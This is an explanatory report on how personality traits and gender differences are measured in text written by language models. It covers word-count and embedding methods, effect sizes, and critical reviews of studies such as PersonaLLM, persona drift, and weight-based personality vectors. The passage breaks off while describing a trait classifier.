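# Measuring personality traits and gender differences in text written by language models

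## Background: how traits and gender are read from words

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Psychologists and computer scientists measure the writing of these programs with methods that earlier researchers built for people. Some ask whether a text resembles the writing of an outgoing or anxious person. Others ask whether it resembles a woman's or a man's writing, or whether it describes women and men in different terms. Researchers first tried the methods on human diaries, student essays, blogs and Facebook posts, where they could check each score against the author's own answers to a questionnaire. How well the methods worked on those texts is the natural standard for judging any score of machine-written text.

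### Traits and questionnaires

A personality trait is a lasting pattern in how someone thinks, feels and behaves. Gjurković (2025) explains in *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* that the pattern also holds across situations and comes in degrees, both of which matter for measurement. Most people score near the middle of any trait scale, which is one reason academic psychologists distrust the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a popular test that sorts everyone into one of sixteen types.

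The dominant trait model is the Big Five. *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media* (Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2013) describes people high in openness as artistic and insightful, those high in conscientiousness as responsible and thorough, those high in extraversion as talkative and active, those high in agreeableness as kind and trusting, and those high in neuroticism as anxious and touchy. Psychologists call the low end of neuroticism emotional stability.

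Research on language models also uses two other personality models, HEXACO and the Dark Triad. HEXACO has six traits. It adds honesty-humility, which ranges from sincerity and fairness to a readiness to flatter and exploit, and it defines agreeableness and neuroticism (which it renames emotionality) somewhat differently. The Dark Triad covers three antagonistic traits: Machiavellianism (cynical manipulation), narcissism (grandiosity and entitlement), and psychopathy (callousness and impulsiveness). Psychologists measure all three on scales meant for ordinary people, and a high score is not a diagnosis.

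Researchers often measure the Big Five with the Big Five Inventory, a set of 44 short phrases that complete the sentence "I see myself as someone who ...", such as "is talkative". Respondents rate their agreement with each phrase from 1 to 5. Each trait has eight to ten phrases, some of them scored in reverse, so a 2 on "is reserved" counts as a 4 for extraversion. The score for a trait is the average across its phrases.

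Psychologists use Cronbach's alpha, a number up to 1, to express reliability, or how consistently people answer the items for one trait. The supplement to *The Kernel of Truth in Text-Based Personality Assessment* (Koutsoumpis, de Vries and colleagues, 2022) reports average alphas for the 44-item inventory ranging from .77 for agreeableness to .87 for extraversion. For a ten-item questionnaire that some studies use to save time, the published manual gives only .45 for openness and .40 for agreeableness. This measurement noise weakens every correlation between a questionnaire and a text, however good the text method is.

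Trait models are based on the lexical hypothesis, the idea that differences between people that matter in daily life end up as words in the language, so that a dictionary is a rough inventory of personality. Bouguettaya and Stuart (2025) recount the history in *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits*. In the 1930s, Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert went through more than 18,000 words, and raters, mostly American, sorted what remained. Raymond Cattell then applied factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying dimensions behind many overlapping ratings. Later work settled on five dimensions, but when Bouguettaya and Stuart used a computer to group 2,818 trait adjectives by meaning alone, the groups did not reproduce them.

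The hypothesis concerns the words people use to describe one another. It does not imply that kind people write the word "kind" more often. Scoring a text for its author's traits requires a second assumption, that people's traits show in their own writing, and this assumption needs its own evidence.

### Two ways to score a text

The following invented text has two sentences and twenty words: "I filled the flat with people last night. Nobody was happy when the music stopped, and I danced until four."

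A lexical score depends on which words occur and how often. The researcher draws up categories of words in advance, counts the hits, and divides by the length of the text:

category score = 100 × (words in the category) ÷ (all words)

The word "I" occurs twice, so first-person singular words make up 2 of the 20 words, or 10%. The articles "a", "an" and "the" also make up 10%, since "the" occurs twice. "Happy" is the only positive emotion word, so positive emotion words make up 5%.

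Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) is a program that uses ready-made word lists to calculate the percentage of a text's words in each of a set of categories. Its 2007 version has 64 categories, from articles and prepositions to family, anger and work, and human judges decided which words belong in each. To infer a trait from these percentages, a researcher has to know how they correlate with questionnaire scores in some group of people.

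The example also shows the method's main weakness, which is that it counts words without considering their context. The count records 5% positive emotion, although "happy" appears only in a sentence saying that nobody was happy. Categories can also mislead when the setting changes. Schwartz and colleagues repeat a warning that "crude" may be a negative word in a student essay but a neutral one in a report on oil. Even a correct count may still be hard to interpret. LIWC's developers call the psychological meaning of personal pronouns "less clear" than the count.

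A semantic score depends on meaning. It usually starts from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a word or sentence, and a program derives it from the contexts in which words occur across a very large body of text. "Apple" and "orange" appear in similar surroundings, so their numbers come out similar. Real embeddings run to hundreds of numbers or more, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that the invented text and two questionnaire-style statements have these embeddings:

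- the text: (3, 4, 0)
- "I am the life of the party": (4, 3, 0)
- "I like to spend my evenings alone": (0, 3, 4)

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists when one treats them as arrows in space. Multiply the lists position by position, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both arrows:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

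Each of the three arrows has length 5; for the text, √(3² + 4² + 0²) = 5. The text's similarity to the party statement is (12 + 12 + 0) ÷ 25 = 0.96, and its similarity to the solitary statement is (0 + 12 + 0) ÷ 25 = 0.48. A researcher could take the difference, 0.96 − 0.48 = 0.48, as the text's score for extraversion. A word list might well have missed the similarity to the party statement, because the word "party" never occurs in the text.

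Gjurković built an assessment system on this principle, matching sentences by Reddit users to items from personality questionnaires. He also shows that the matching can go wrong when two sentences share a topic but disagree. For example, a sentence about an outgoing man who enjoys social gatherings is similar as text to one about an outgoing man who dislikes parties, but the two have opposite meanings.

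This report also counts trained classifiers and judge models as semantic tools. A trained classifier learns which combination of features best predicts traits or gender from many texts whose authors' traits or gender are known, so the researcher no longer has to choose the statements or weights by hand. A judge model is a language model that a researcher asks to rate the traits in a text. It can take negation, irony and context into account, but nobody can fully inspect the grounds for its rating.

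The trait profile of a text or a model is the set of scores that a tool gives that text, or the model's texts taken together, on several traits.

### How large is a difference?

Most studies in this field compare two groups of texts, and most report the result as Cohen's d. It is the difference between the two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread within the groups:

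d = (M₁ − M₂) ÷ s

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. If the scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that a randomly chosen member of the higher group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the lower group about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. At d = 0.8, it is 71 times.

A correlation, r, describes how closely two measures rise and fall together across people or texts. It ranges from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for. A correlation of .14 thus accounts for about 2% of the variation.

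Some papers give only a t-statistic. It is the same difference in averages, divided by the uncertainty of that difference, so it grows with the number of texts. Values beyond about 2 in either direction usually count as statistically significant. For two independent groups of n₁ and n₂ texts, the conversion is

d = t × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

With 100 texts per group, t = 2 corresponds to d = 0.28. With 10,000 per group, the same t corresponds to d = 0.03, a negligible difference. This matters more for language models than for people, because a researcher can have a model write ten thousand texts in an afternoon, enough to make almost any difference statistically significant.

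### Traits in human writing

How often people use different kinds of words is only weakly related to their personality traits. Koutsoumpis and colleagues pooled 31 samples with 85,724 people and compared 52 LIWC word categories with the Big Five. When people rated their own personality, the strongest correlation for each trait was between .08 and .14, and all 52 categories together explained on average 5.1% of the variation in a trait. The correlations were mostly stronger in longer texts.

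The table lists the category most strongly correlated with each trait and one other that came close, from the supplement by Koutsoumpis and colleagues. The correlations are corrected for the unreliability of the questionnaires, and the signs for neuroticism are the reverse of those for emotional stability.

| Trait | Strongest category | Correlation | Another category | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
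| Openness | words of more than six letters | .11 | articles | .09 |
| Conscientiousness | negative emotion | −.12 | swearing | −.11 |
| Extraversion | social words | .08 | tentative words | −.07 |
| Agreeableness | anger | −.14 | swearing | −.10 |
| Neuroticism | negative emotion | .12 | "I", "me", "my" | .10 |

The directions of the correlations make sense. For example, disagreeable people write more angry words. But a correlation of −.14 is too weak for anyone to pick out a disagreeable person from a few paragraphs.

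When other people supplied the personality ratings, the strongest correlations ranged from .18 to .39, and the word categories explained 38.5% of the variation. Only five studies had such ratings, so the evidence is thinner, but words seem to match the impression a person makes much more closely than what that person reports about themselves. Of the 260 possible pairs of trait and category, only 20 showed a link with both kinds of rating; these are the "kernel of truth" of the title. A judge model rating machine-written text is in the position of the outside observer, and if its ratings agree with word counts, the agreement may only mean that both follow common ideas of how an extravert sounds.

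Better methods predict traits more accurately, but the gains are limited. Schwartz and colleagues collected 15.4 million Facebook messages from just under 75,000 volunteers who had also taken a Big Five questionnaire. They trained one set of models on LIWC categories and another on words, phrases and automatically found topics, then tested both on the quarter of volunteers they had held out of training. With LIWC alone, predicted and actual trait scores correlated between .21 (neuroticism) and .29 (conscientiousness and openness). Words, phrases and topics raised the correlations to between .31 (agreeableness and neuroticism) and .42 (openness), and adding the LIWC categories to these features did not improve the predictions. A correlation of .42 still leaves more than four fifths of the variation in openness unexplained, even with at least 1,000 words from each person.

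Data from the same volunteers show that such work needs large samples. In a search for individual words and phrases linked to gender, a random sample of 50 users produced no significant results, a sample of 500 produced seven, and a sample of 50,000 produced 13,152. Findings from one group of writers also do not always hold for another. For openness, roughly half of the LIWC correlations on Facebook were in the opposite direction from those in an earlier study of bloggers.

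### Women's and men's writing

Gender is easier to predict from text than personality is. Using the same Facebook messages, Schwartz and colleagues' models identified gender correctly for 78.4% of users from LIWC categories and for 91.9% from the richer features. Always guessing "woman" would have been right for about 62% of users, the share who were women.

Differences between women's and men's writing are mostly small. In *Gender Differences in Language Use*, Newman, Groom and colleagues (2008) used LIWC to analyse over 14,000 text files from 70 studies and found differences in 35 categories, most of them no larger than d = 0.2. Women used more personal pronouns, emotion words and intensifiers such as "really" and "so", and wrote more about family and social life. Men used more articles, quantity words and swear words, and wrote more about money and work. *The and a sex*, a Language Log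 post on men's greater use of articles, points out that such effects are small but can be quite reliable with careful measurement.

*Women are Warmer but No Less Assertive than Men* (Park, Yaden and colleagues, 2016) examined gender differences in content, using data from the same Facebook application as Schwartz and colleagues. Instead of fixed categories, it used 1,281 topics, which are clusters of words that a program had found to occur together in messages. Across 52,401 users, the average difference between women and men, ignoring its direction, was d = 0.12. Only five topics reached 0.5. The topic most typical of women, with words such as "excited", "tomorrow" and "yay", had a difference of 0.63. If scores follow a bell curve, a random woman would outscore a random man on that topic 67 times in 100. The topics most typical of men were politics and winning or losing games, both at 0.47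 in the other direction, followed closely by swearing.

Differences this small can support an accuracy above 90% because they add up across many features. If a hundred independent features each differed by 0.12, a program that used them all could separate the two groups by 0.12 × √100 = 1.2, which is large by any convention. Real topics overlap, so the gain is smaller. A classifier may still assign a high probability to one gender for a text in which no single feature looks feminine or masculine to a reader.

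Earlier research had described women's language as warmer and men's as more assertive. Park and colleagues then tested this without human raters, using a second group of 15,827 users who had filled in a 100-item personality questionnaire. They correlated the use of each topic with these users' personality scores, holding age and gender constant. They calculated a topic's warmth as 0.92 times its correlation with agreeableness plus 0.38 times its correlation with extraversion, and its assertiveness as 0.92 times its correlation with extraversion minus 0.38 times its correlation with agreeableness.

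Topics that women favoured more tended to be warmer, with a correlation of .61 across topics. They also tended to be more assertive, but that correlation was .17, and a small number of enthusiastic topics ("love", "amazing", "wonderful") produced most of it. Men's topics covered the whole range of assertiveness, from swearing at the high end to computer trouble at the low end.

The result on warmth agrees with much earlier work, but the result on assertiveness depends on the definition. Under this labelling, the most assertive language on Facebook is about parties and clubs, because outgoing people write about them. Campbell Leaper and Melanie Ayres did find men more assertive in an earlier meta-analysis, but they defined assertive language as commands, suggestions, criticism and disagreement. Park and colleagues concede that their broader definition may have affected the result. They also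 suggest that Facebook may reduce status differences, since everyone there is a "friend". The users were young, with a median age of 22 or 23, and had volunteered for a personality test, so their posts provide a baseline for informal writing to friends around 2010, but only a loose one for essays, stories or office emails.

Personality traits and gender are also confounded in text. Gjurković points out that women's greater use of emotional words can be mistaken for agreeableness or neuroticism if the trait score doesn't account for gender.

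### Three questions inside "gender differences"

The previous few paragraphs are all about who wrote the text. Studies of language models also use "gender differences" to mean two other things, and a result on one of the three is weak evidence about the other two.

Author-style gender is how closely a text resembles texts by women or by men. Researchers usually measure it with word counts or with a classifier trained on human authors. Topic strongly affects these scores, so a model that has to write about football will tend to score as male on a scale trained on Facebook text, whatever its style.

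Stereotype content is the extent to which a text describes people in terms conventionally associated with women or men. Suppose a model writes two job references, calling Anna "warm and supportive" and Paul "brilliant and driven". The references differ in stereotype content even if every classifier attributes both to a male author, because stereotype content depends on how people are described and not on the writer's gender.

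A model's text can also vary with the gender of the person it addresses. Suppose Anna and Paul each ask the same model how to negotiate a salary. If the advice differs when only the name has changed, the model is responding to the reader's gender. It could do so in neutral prose with no stereotyped adjectives, by recommending a lower figure to one of them. Measuring this requires pairs of requests that are identical except for gender, and the Facebook studies provide no baseline for it.

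### The model or the prompt

A human trait is by definition something that persists from one situation to the next. A language model writes in answer to a prompt, the text that a user or researcher gives it. The prompt may include a persona, which is an instruction to write as, say, a shy person or a woman of forty. Researchers call text written without a persona the model's default output, but even then the prompt sets a topic, a genre and a tone. If the resulting story scores high on extraversion, the cause may be the model's training, the persona, the request for a story about a wedding, or a scoring method that counts exclamation marks as a sign of extraversion. One score from one prompt is not enough to separate these causes. Researchers need to test several models on several prompts in the same study, so that they can estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from each.

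## Stories by assigned characters, scored by word counts: PersonaLLM

In *PersonaLLM*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether a personality assigned in a prompt shows up in the writing. They assigned many different personalities to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, asked each character for a story and counted the words. The first version of the study, from May 2023, used the GPT-3.5 model text-davinci-003 with 320 personas, half female and half male. The second, published under the same short title at a computational linguistics conference (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), tested a later GPT-3.5 model and GPT-4 with 320 personas each and left gender out. All three models are long out of date, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest, but researchers were still using versions of the design in 2026.

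### The prompts

A persona in the 2024 version is a single sentence. It begins "You are a character who is" and continues with five descriptors, one from each of these pairs:

- extroverted or introverted
- agreeable or antagonistic
- conscientious or unconscientious
- neurotic or emotionally stable
- open or closed to experience

The pairs allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Jiang and colleagues ran each one ten times, with enough randomness in the model's settings to make the answers vary, so the 320 personas represent only 32 distinct characters. For any one trait, 160 personas have the high descriptor and 160 the low one.

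Each persona first filled in the 44-item Big Five Inventory. It then received the request "Please share a personal story in 800 words", along with an instruction not to mention its personality traits explicitly. In the 2023 version, the prompt still contained the questionnaire answers. The model could draw on them when writing the story, so the questionnaire and the story were not independent measurements, even when they matched.

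### Questionnaire answers

The personas' questionnaire scores followed their descriptors closely. The table gives Cohen's d between the high and low personas in the 2024 version, including a smaller test of Meta's LLaMA 2.

| Trait | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | LLaMA 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 2.90 | 6.30 | 2.61 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.56 | 4.39 | 1.16 |
| Extraversion | 7.81 | 5.47 | 2.86 |
| Agreeableness | 5.93 | 4.22 | 1.34 |
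| Neuroticism | 1.83 | 5.17 | 1.63 |

All of these effects are large, and the two groups hardly overlap at a d of 5. But answering the questionnaire comes close to repeating the instructions. One of the descriptors is "emotionally stable", and one of the 44 items is "is emotionally stable, not easily upset".

Cohen's d can also be large when the difference between average scores is small, because it divides that difference by the spread within each group, and personas that share most of a prompt give similar answers. LLaMA 2 barely played antagonistic characters. Its antagonistic personas rated themselves 3.69 out of 5 for agreeableness on average, which is above the midpoint of the scale. Its agreeable personas averaged 4.14, less than half a point higher, yet d is 1.34.

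### Word counts in the stories

The stories are a harder test, because the model has to turn a descriptor into 800 words about something else. Jiang and colleagues ran them through LIWC-22, a newer version of the word-counting program, and used 81 of its categories. They then calculated a point-biserial correlation between each category and each assigned trait. This is an ordinary correlation in which one of the two measures has only two values, here high and low:

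r = (M₁ − M₀) ÷ s × √(p × q)

M₁ and M₀ are the average category scores of the high and low personas, s is the standard deviation of the scores across all stories, and p and q are the shares of stories in the two groups. With half the stories in each group, √(p × q) is 0.5. If positive words make up 4% of the extroverts' stories and 3% of the introverts', with a standard deviation of 1.25 points, the correlation is (4 − 3) ÷ 1.25 × 0.5 = .40.

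Several links appeared in both GPT models and in a collection of human essays:

- Extraversion went with a positive tone and with affiliation words such as "we" and "help".
- Agreeableness went with affiliation words and with fewer words about conflict and moral judgement.
- Neuroticism went with words about anxiety and mental health.
- Openness went with curiosity words such as "wonder".

None of the categories that the paper singles out for conscientiousness was linked to the trait in all three sets of texts.

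The main results give only the direction of each link. For its size, an appendix correlates the word counts with the personas' own questionnaire scores. Among GPT-3.5 personas, agreeableness correlated −.66 with conflict words, and among GPT-4 personas −.51. GPT-4's openness correlated .55 with curiosity words. (The appendix also prints −.59 for GPT-4's neuroticism and negative emotion, but the wording beside it and the main results both point the other way, so the minus sign is probably a mistake.)

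A correlation of −.66 accounts for about 44% of the variation, compared with about 2% for the strongest link that Koutsoumpis and colleagues found between self-rated traits and word categories in human texts. Part of this gap comes from the design, because every persona is at one end of every trait while most people are near the middle. Even so, the personas' stories look like exaggerated versions of human tendencies. Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, found a similar pattern in dialogue. Positive emotion words made up about 10.3% of the text from agents with agreeable personas and 4.6% from those with disagreeable personas. Those averages hardly changed between a friendly chat and an angry dispute over a refund.

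### Overlap with human essays

To judge how human the patterns were, Jiang and colleagues compared the models' stories with essays written between 1997 and 2004 by 2,467 people, who wrote down their thoughts as they occurred to them and also rated their own personalities. The table shows how many LIWC categories were significantly linked to each trait in these essays, and how many of those were also significant in each model's stories.

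| Trait | Human essays | Shared by GPT-3.5 | Shared by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 36 | 2 | 17 |
| Conscientiousness | 31 | 1 | 11 |
| Extraversion | 18 | 16 | 10 |
| Agreeableness | 23 | 16 | 13 |
| Neuroticism | 27 | 7 | 15 |
| All five | 135 | 42 | 66 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is closer to human writing than GPT-3.5. This holds for the total and for three traits, but GPT-3.5 was closer on extraversion and agreeableness.

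The count is also a rough measure of similarity. With 2,467 essays, a correlation of about .04 is significant, while with 320 stories it must be about .11. A category that correlated .06 with a trait in both sets of texts would therefore be on the human list but count as a miss for the model. The count also doesn't penalize a model for links that aren't found in the human essays, so a model that exaggerated every stereotype could get a high overlap. For example, both GPT models gave conscientious characters more achievement words, which fits the popular idea of a conscientious person but had no significant counterpart in the essays. The texts also differ in kind, since the models wrote polished personal stories and the essays are streams of thought. Jiang and colleagues warn against treating the essays as an absolute standard.

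### Female and male personas

The 2023 version compared the stories of 160 female and 160 male personas. Of the LIWC categories, only culture words (d = 0.24) and technology words (d = 0.27) differed significantly.

A test at p < 0.05 gives a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no real difference. With about 81 categories, the expected number of false alarms is

81 × 0.05 ≈ 4

Two significant categories are therefore fewer than chance would produce on average. If the categories were independent, chance would produce at least two about 92% of the time. They are not fully independent, and these two are especially closely related. LIWC-22 treats technology as a subcategory of culture, so the same words may account for both results.

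Both differences are also only marginally significant. With 160 stories per gender, t is d ÷ 0.112, which gives 2.1 for culture and 2.4 for technology, just past the threshold of about 2. The Bonferroni correction, a standard adjustment for multiple tests, divides the 0.05 significance level by the number of tests. With 81 tests, the threshold for t rises to about 3.5, which requires a d of 0.39, well above the value for either category.

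Gender may still have made a difference that the study was too small to detect. With 160 stories per gender, a difference has to reach about 0.22 to be significant even without the correction, and a true difference has to be about 0.31 for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Differences between women's and men's own writing are mostly smaller than that. The study would detect a true difference of 0.2 only about 43% of the time, and one of 0.12, the average that Park and colleagues found for Facebook topics, only 19% of the time.

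The study could rule out larger effects, however, because it had about a 99% chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 in any given category. So text-davinci-003 probably did not exaggerate gender in its word counts the way the later models exaggerated traits. A classifier that combined many small differences might still have told the female and male personas apart.

Chance affects the trait results too. Five traits and 81 categories make 405 tests, about 20 of which would be significant even if the traits and categories were unrelated. A correlation of .5 remains significant after any correction for multiple testing, but some of the weaker correlations in the overlap counts may not.

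### Trait words that leak from the prompt

Many stories named the traits they were not supposed to mention. Jiang and colleagues searched the 2024 stories for the trait descriptors and close variants, such as words beginning with "introver" or "neuroti". They found at least one in 309 of the 320 GPT-3.5 stories (96.56%) and 102 of the 320 GPT-4 stories (31.87%).

Word counts don't distinguish a copied label from a characteristic way of writing. If "neurotic" belongs to one of the counted categories, a sentence such as "being neurotic, I checked the door again" raises that category's score regardless of the rest of the story. GPT-3.5's neurotic personas stood out most for mental health words, with a correlation of .46, and some of that may be repeated wording from the prompt. The paper describes removing stories that repeat the assigned traits, but only for the human readers, so the word counts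 appear to include those stories. Recounting without the trait words would have shown how much they affected the scores.

The search also missed paraphrases. In one of the stories that human readers judged, the narrator is "an individual who thrives in the company of others", which is as informative as "extrovert". Another story calls a neighbour "an extrovert", so the filter should have removed it.

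Later models still leaked their assigned traits into their writing. Molchanova, Mikhailova and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality*, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x22B and Claude 3 Haiku with prompts that described each trait. Claude 3 Haiku sometimes disclosed its assigned traits despite instructions, so the researchers had to mask or remove those passages. They also asked human annotators to highlight the words that revealed a personality. About 16% of the language patterns in the generated texts came from the prompts. Removing trait names therefore only partly solves the problem, because a model can also borrow words from the trait descriptions.

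### What human readers noticed

Word counts can differ without any reader noticing, so Jiang and colleagues gave 32 GPT-4 stories, one for each combination of traits, to American readers whose first language was English. Five readers rated each story's author from 1 to 5 on every trait. Only some readers knew that an AI had written the stories. A rating of 4 or 5 counted as a guess of "high", 1 or 2 as "low" and 3 as neutral. The table shows the percentage of correct guesses.

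| Trait | One reader, not told | One reader, told | Majority, not told | Majority, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 46 | 40 | 53 | 41 |
| Conscientiousness | 47 | 46 | 59 | 53 |
| Extraversion | 68 | 60 | 84 | 72 |
| Agreeableness | 51 | 48 | 69 | 53 |
| Neuroticism | 41 | 39 | 59 | 41 |

The paper compares these figures with a chance level of 50%, which is too high. A neutral rating is never correct, so someone who picked one of the five numbers at random would be right 40% of the time. Single readers therefore did slightly better relative to chance than the paper implies, but a score of 41% for neuroticism is still no better than guessing.

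Majority votes did better, but each trait's result rests on only 32 stories, so a vote that was right half the time would often reach 60% by luck. Extraversion, with 27 of 32 correct, is well above that level, and agreeableness, with 22, is borderline. The results for the other three traits could be luck. By contrast, the same model's questionnaire effects were 4 to 6 standard deviations. The personas almost always described themselves as conscientious or neurotic, but people reading their stories mostly couldn't detect those traits.

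Extraversion may be easier to see because stories show characters either with other people or alone. It was also the first descriptor in the prompt, and a model may give more weight to what comes first. Shuffling the descriptors would have distinguished between these explanations.

Readers who knew that an AI wrote the stories were less accurate on every trait. The largest drop for single readers was 8 points, on extraversion. With 160 ratings in each condition, that is about one and a half standard errors, which is not convincing alone. The correlation between readers' ratings and the personas' questionnaire scores is better evidence. It fell from .64 to .42 for extraversion, and from .22 to a value that was no longer significant for openness. Readers who knew also rated the stories as less personal, at 3.99 out of 5 compared with 4.32. They may have been less willing to imagine a personality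 behind the text, but the study did not test why.

GPT-4 judged extraversion much more accurately, with 97% correct, and scored between 56% and 69% on the other traits. However, it was judging stories that GPT-4 had written, and it also gave them near-perfect marks for quality, consistent with the known tendency of judge models to favour text like their own. Both people and GPT-4 only had to choose between high and low. *Stories of Your Life as Others* (2026) attempts the harder task of recovering a full profile from a life story.

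### Personas that read each other's stories

In PersonaLLM, each character writes alone. Frisch and Giulianelli (2024), in *LLM Agents in Interaction*, reused its prompts with GPT-3.5 but let one persona see another's story before writing. They kept only two characters, a "creative" one with the high descriptor for all five traits, including neurotic, and an "analytical" one with the low descriptor for all five.

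When the characters wrote alone, a simple classifier identified the character from LIWC counts with 98.5% accuracy. Some of that accuracy probably came from leakage, since Frisch and Giulianelli report that stories often contained phrases like "as an extrovert". They then put a story by one character into the other's prompt and repeated the request for a personal story. Accuracy fell to 66.15%, compared with 50% for guessing between two equally common characters.

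Before the exchange, extraversion scores correlated .70 with positive emotion words and −.66 with anger words. Afterwards the correlations were weaker and reversed, at −.23 and .27, so personas with high extraversion scores now tended to write angrier stories. Frisch and Giulianelli describe this as alignment with a conversational partner, and found more of it in the creative character. A simpler explanation is that the model picked up vocabulary from its prompt, much as it picked up trait names. Giving the personas an unrelated angry or cheerful text to read would help to distinguish between these explanations.

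Even writing a story alone changed the questionnaire answers. The analytical character's average answer on the conscientiousness items rose from 2.0 out of 5 before writing to 3.6 after one story, while the creative character's answers stayed almost the same. A persona prompt can thus lose much of its effect after one task, and the loss can differ between characters. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites the study alongside other evidence of drift, including an experiment in which LLaMA-2-70B moved away from its assigned character within eight rounds of talking to itself.

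A debate gives personas more opportunity to affect each other. *Can LLM Agents Maintain a Persona in Discourse?* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2025) paired GPT-4o with three other models to argue about 100 topics, in turns of under 50 words. According to LIWC-22, GPT-4o's text matched its assigned level of agreeableness 68% and 65% of the time with two of the models, but only 52% of the time with the third, a DeepSeek model. The DeepSeek model also followed instructions poorly, so the lower rate may be due more to the quality of its replies than to their content.

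Results for the same debates depended heavily on the scoring method. When scored by word counts, no model matched its assigned level of openness more than 51% of the time. Judge models, including GPT-4o, recognised high openness more than 90% of the time. Part of the judges' success came from a bias towards answering "high", since they were much worse at recognising low openness.

### Traits added to a model's weights

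If a trait word in the prompt can leak into the text, one solution is to take it out of the prompt. Researchers can instead change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each trait they trained one copy of the model on 10,000 dialogues showing a high level of the trait and another on 10,000 showing a low level. They then subtracted the original weights from the trained ones:

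personality vector = trained weights − original weights

Adding a vector back to the original model, multiplied by a chosen strength, produces a model with more or less of the trait:

new weights = original weights + strength × personality vector

This technique is a form of model merging, and it requires no training once the vectors exist. Sun and colleagues varied the strength from 0.1 to 2. A strength of 1 reproduces the trained copy, and above 1 the trait is stronger than in that copy. When they adjusted one trait at a time, strength correlated above .9 with scores on an interview version of the Big Five Inventory, in which GPT-4o rated the model's open-ended answers.

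Sun and colleagues followed PersonaLLM and asked each model for a 300-word self-description. They computed a word-count score for each trait by rescaling five LIWC-22 categories to run from 0 to 1 and averaging them. When they added vectors for all five traits at once, the best merging method produced an average correlation of .65 between intended strength and interview scores, but only .30 with word-count scores. Ordinary persona prompts showed a similar gap, with correlations of .83 and .29. The gap between interview scores and word-count scores therefore does not depend on having trait words in the prompt.

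The scoring formula may account for some of the gap. As printed, it adds all five categories together, even where one should count against the trait. For example, the agreeableness score includes negative emotion words alongside friendship and politeness. If the calculation followed the printed formula, parts of each score cancelled each other out, and the true link between the vectors and the writing is stronger than .30.

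Subtracting a vector did not reliably reverse the trait. Subtracting the vector for low openness should have made the model more open, but its openness score in the interview fell from 4.24 to 3.44, and its scores on the other four traits also fell below the original model's. In some answers, the model instead gave disclaimers about being an AI without feelings. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the vectors, which all contain general conversational habits that subtraction removes along with the trait.

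A different approach is to add a small set of new weights and leave the rest of the model largely unchanged. *PsychAdapter* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) trained such an add-on for Google's Gemma 2B on blogs and social media posts, so that a user can set each trait as a number instead of describing it in words. Two psychologists sorted groups of five short texts into low, neutral and high levels of a trait and were right 87.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. Their task was easier than that of PersonaLLM's readers because they saw extreme settings of one trait with the others held at average. The trait labels in the training data came from a program that estimates personality from text, so the add-on may have learned how that program characterizes an extravert, including any stereotypes.

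More recently, *FATE-5* (Cho, Kim and Cheong, 2026) compared changing a model's weights with prompting it. Pairs of Llama-3-8B agents with different trait levels held conversations, and people judged which speaker showed more of a given trait. They chose correctly 73.3% of the time with persona prompts and 78.7% with trained weights, where guessing would give 50%. The prompted conversations scored higher for naturalness, at 74.4 out of 100 against 67.8 for the trained ones. With a third method, which pushes the model's internal activity in the direction of a trait, people chose correctly 78.5% of the time, but the conversations scored only 20.2 for naturalness.

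## Replies to Reddit posts, scored by trained classifiers

Sotto Porat and Rabinovich (2025), in *Who are you, ChatGPT?*, assigned no traits to the models they studied, whereas PersonaLLM and the studies that followed it gave a model a personality and then looked for it in the text. They had six models reply to Reddit posts, then ran the replies and people's comments on the same posts through the same classifiers. They avoided questionnaires because a model's answers may show only that it can identify a plausible answer.

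### The posts and the prompt

Sotto Porat and Rabinovich took posts labeled as questions or discussions from 175 subreddits, which are Reddit forums that each cover one subject. In one post, a user asks how the discovery of microbes on another planet would affect society. Another is from a bodybuilder whose school doesn't let pupils bring their own food. They kept only comments of 100 to 300 words, which left about 13,000 posts and more than 30,000 comments. They used 11,678 of these comments as the human-written text in the comparison.

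The models were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B, all of which now have successors. Each model received the title and text of a post, with an instruction that began "Behave like several social media users". It had to write as many comments as the researchers had collected from people for that post, and to vary them as if different people had written them. Every model ran at two temperatures, 0 and 0.7. Temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, made almost no difference to the scores, so the model figures below come from the runs at 0 unless stated otherwise.

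People and models responded to the same posts, so their comments covered roughly the same subjects. But some models wrote far more or fewer comments than the researchers wanted, with totals between 7,183 and 16,350, so some subjects may make up a larger share of one model's comments than of another's. Mixtral's comments were also short, averaging 76 words compared with 156 for people.

### How the trait classifier works

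The classifier first turns a comment into an embedding. It then applies logistic regression, a standard method that multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b))

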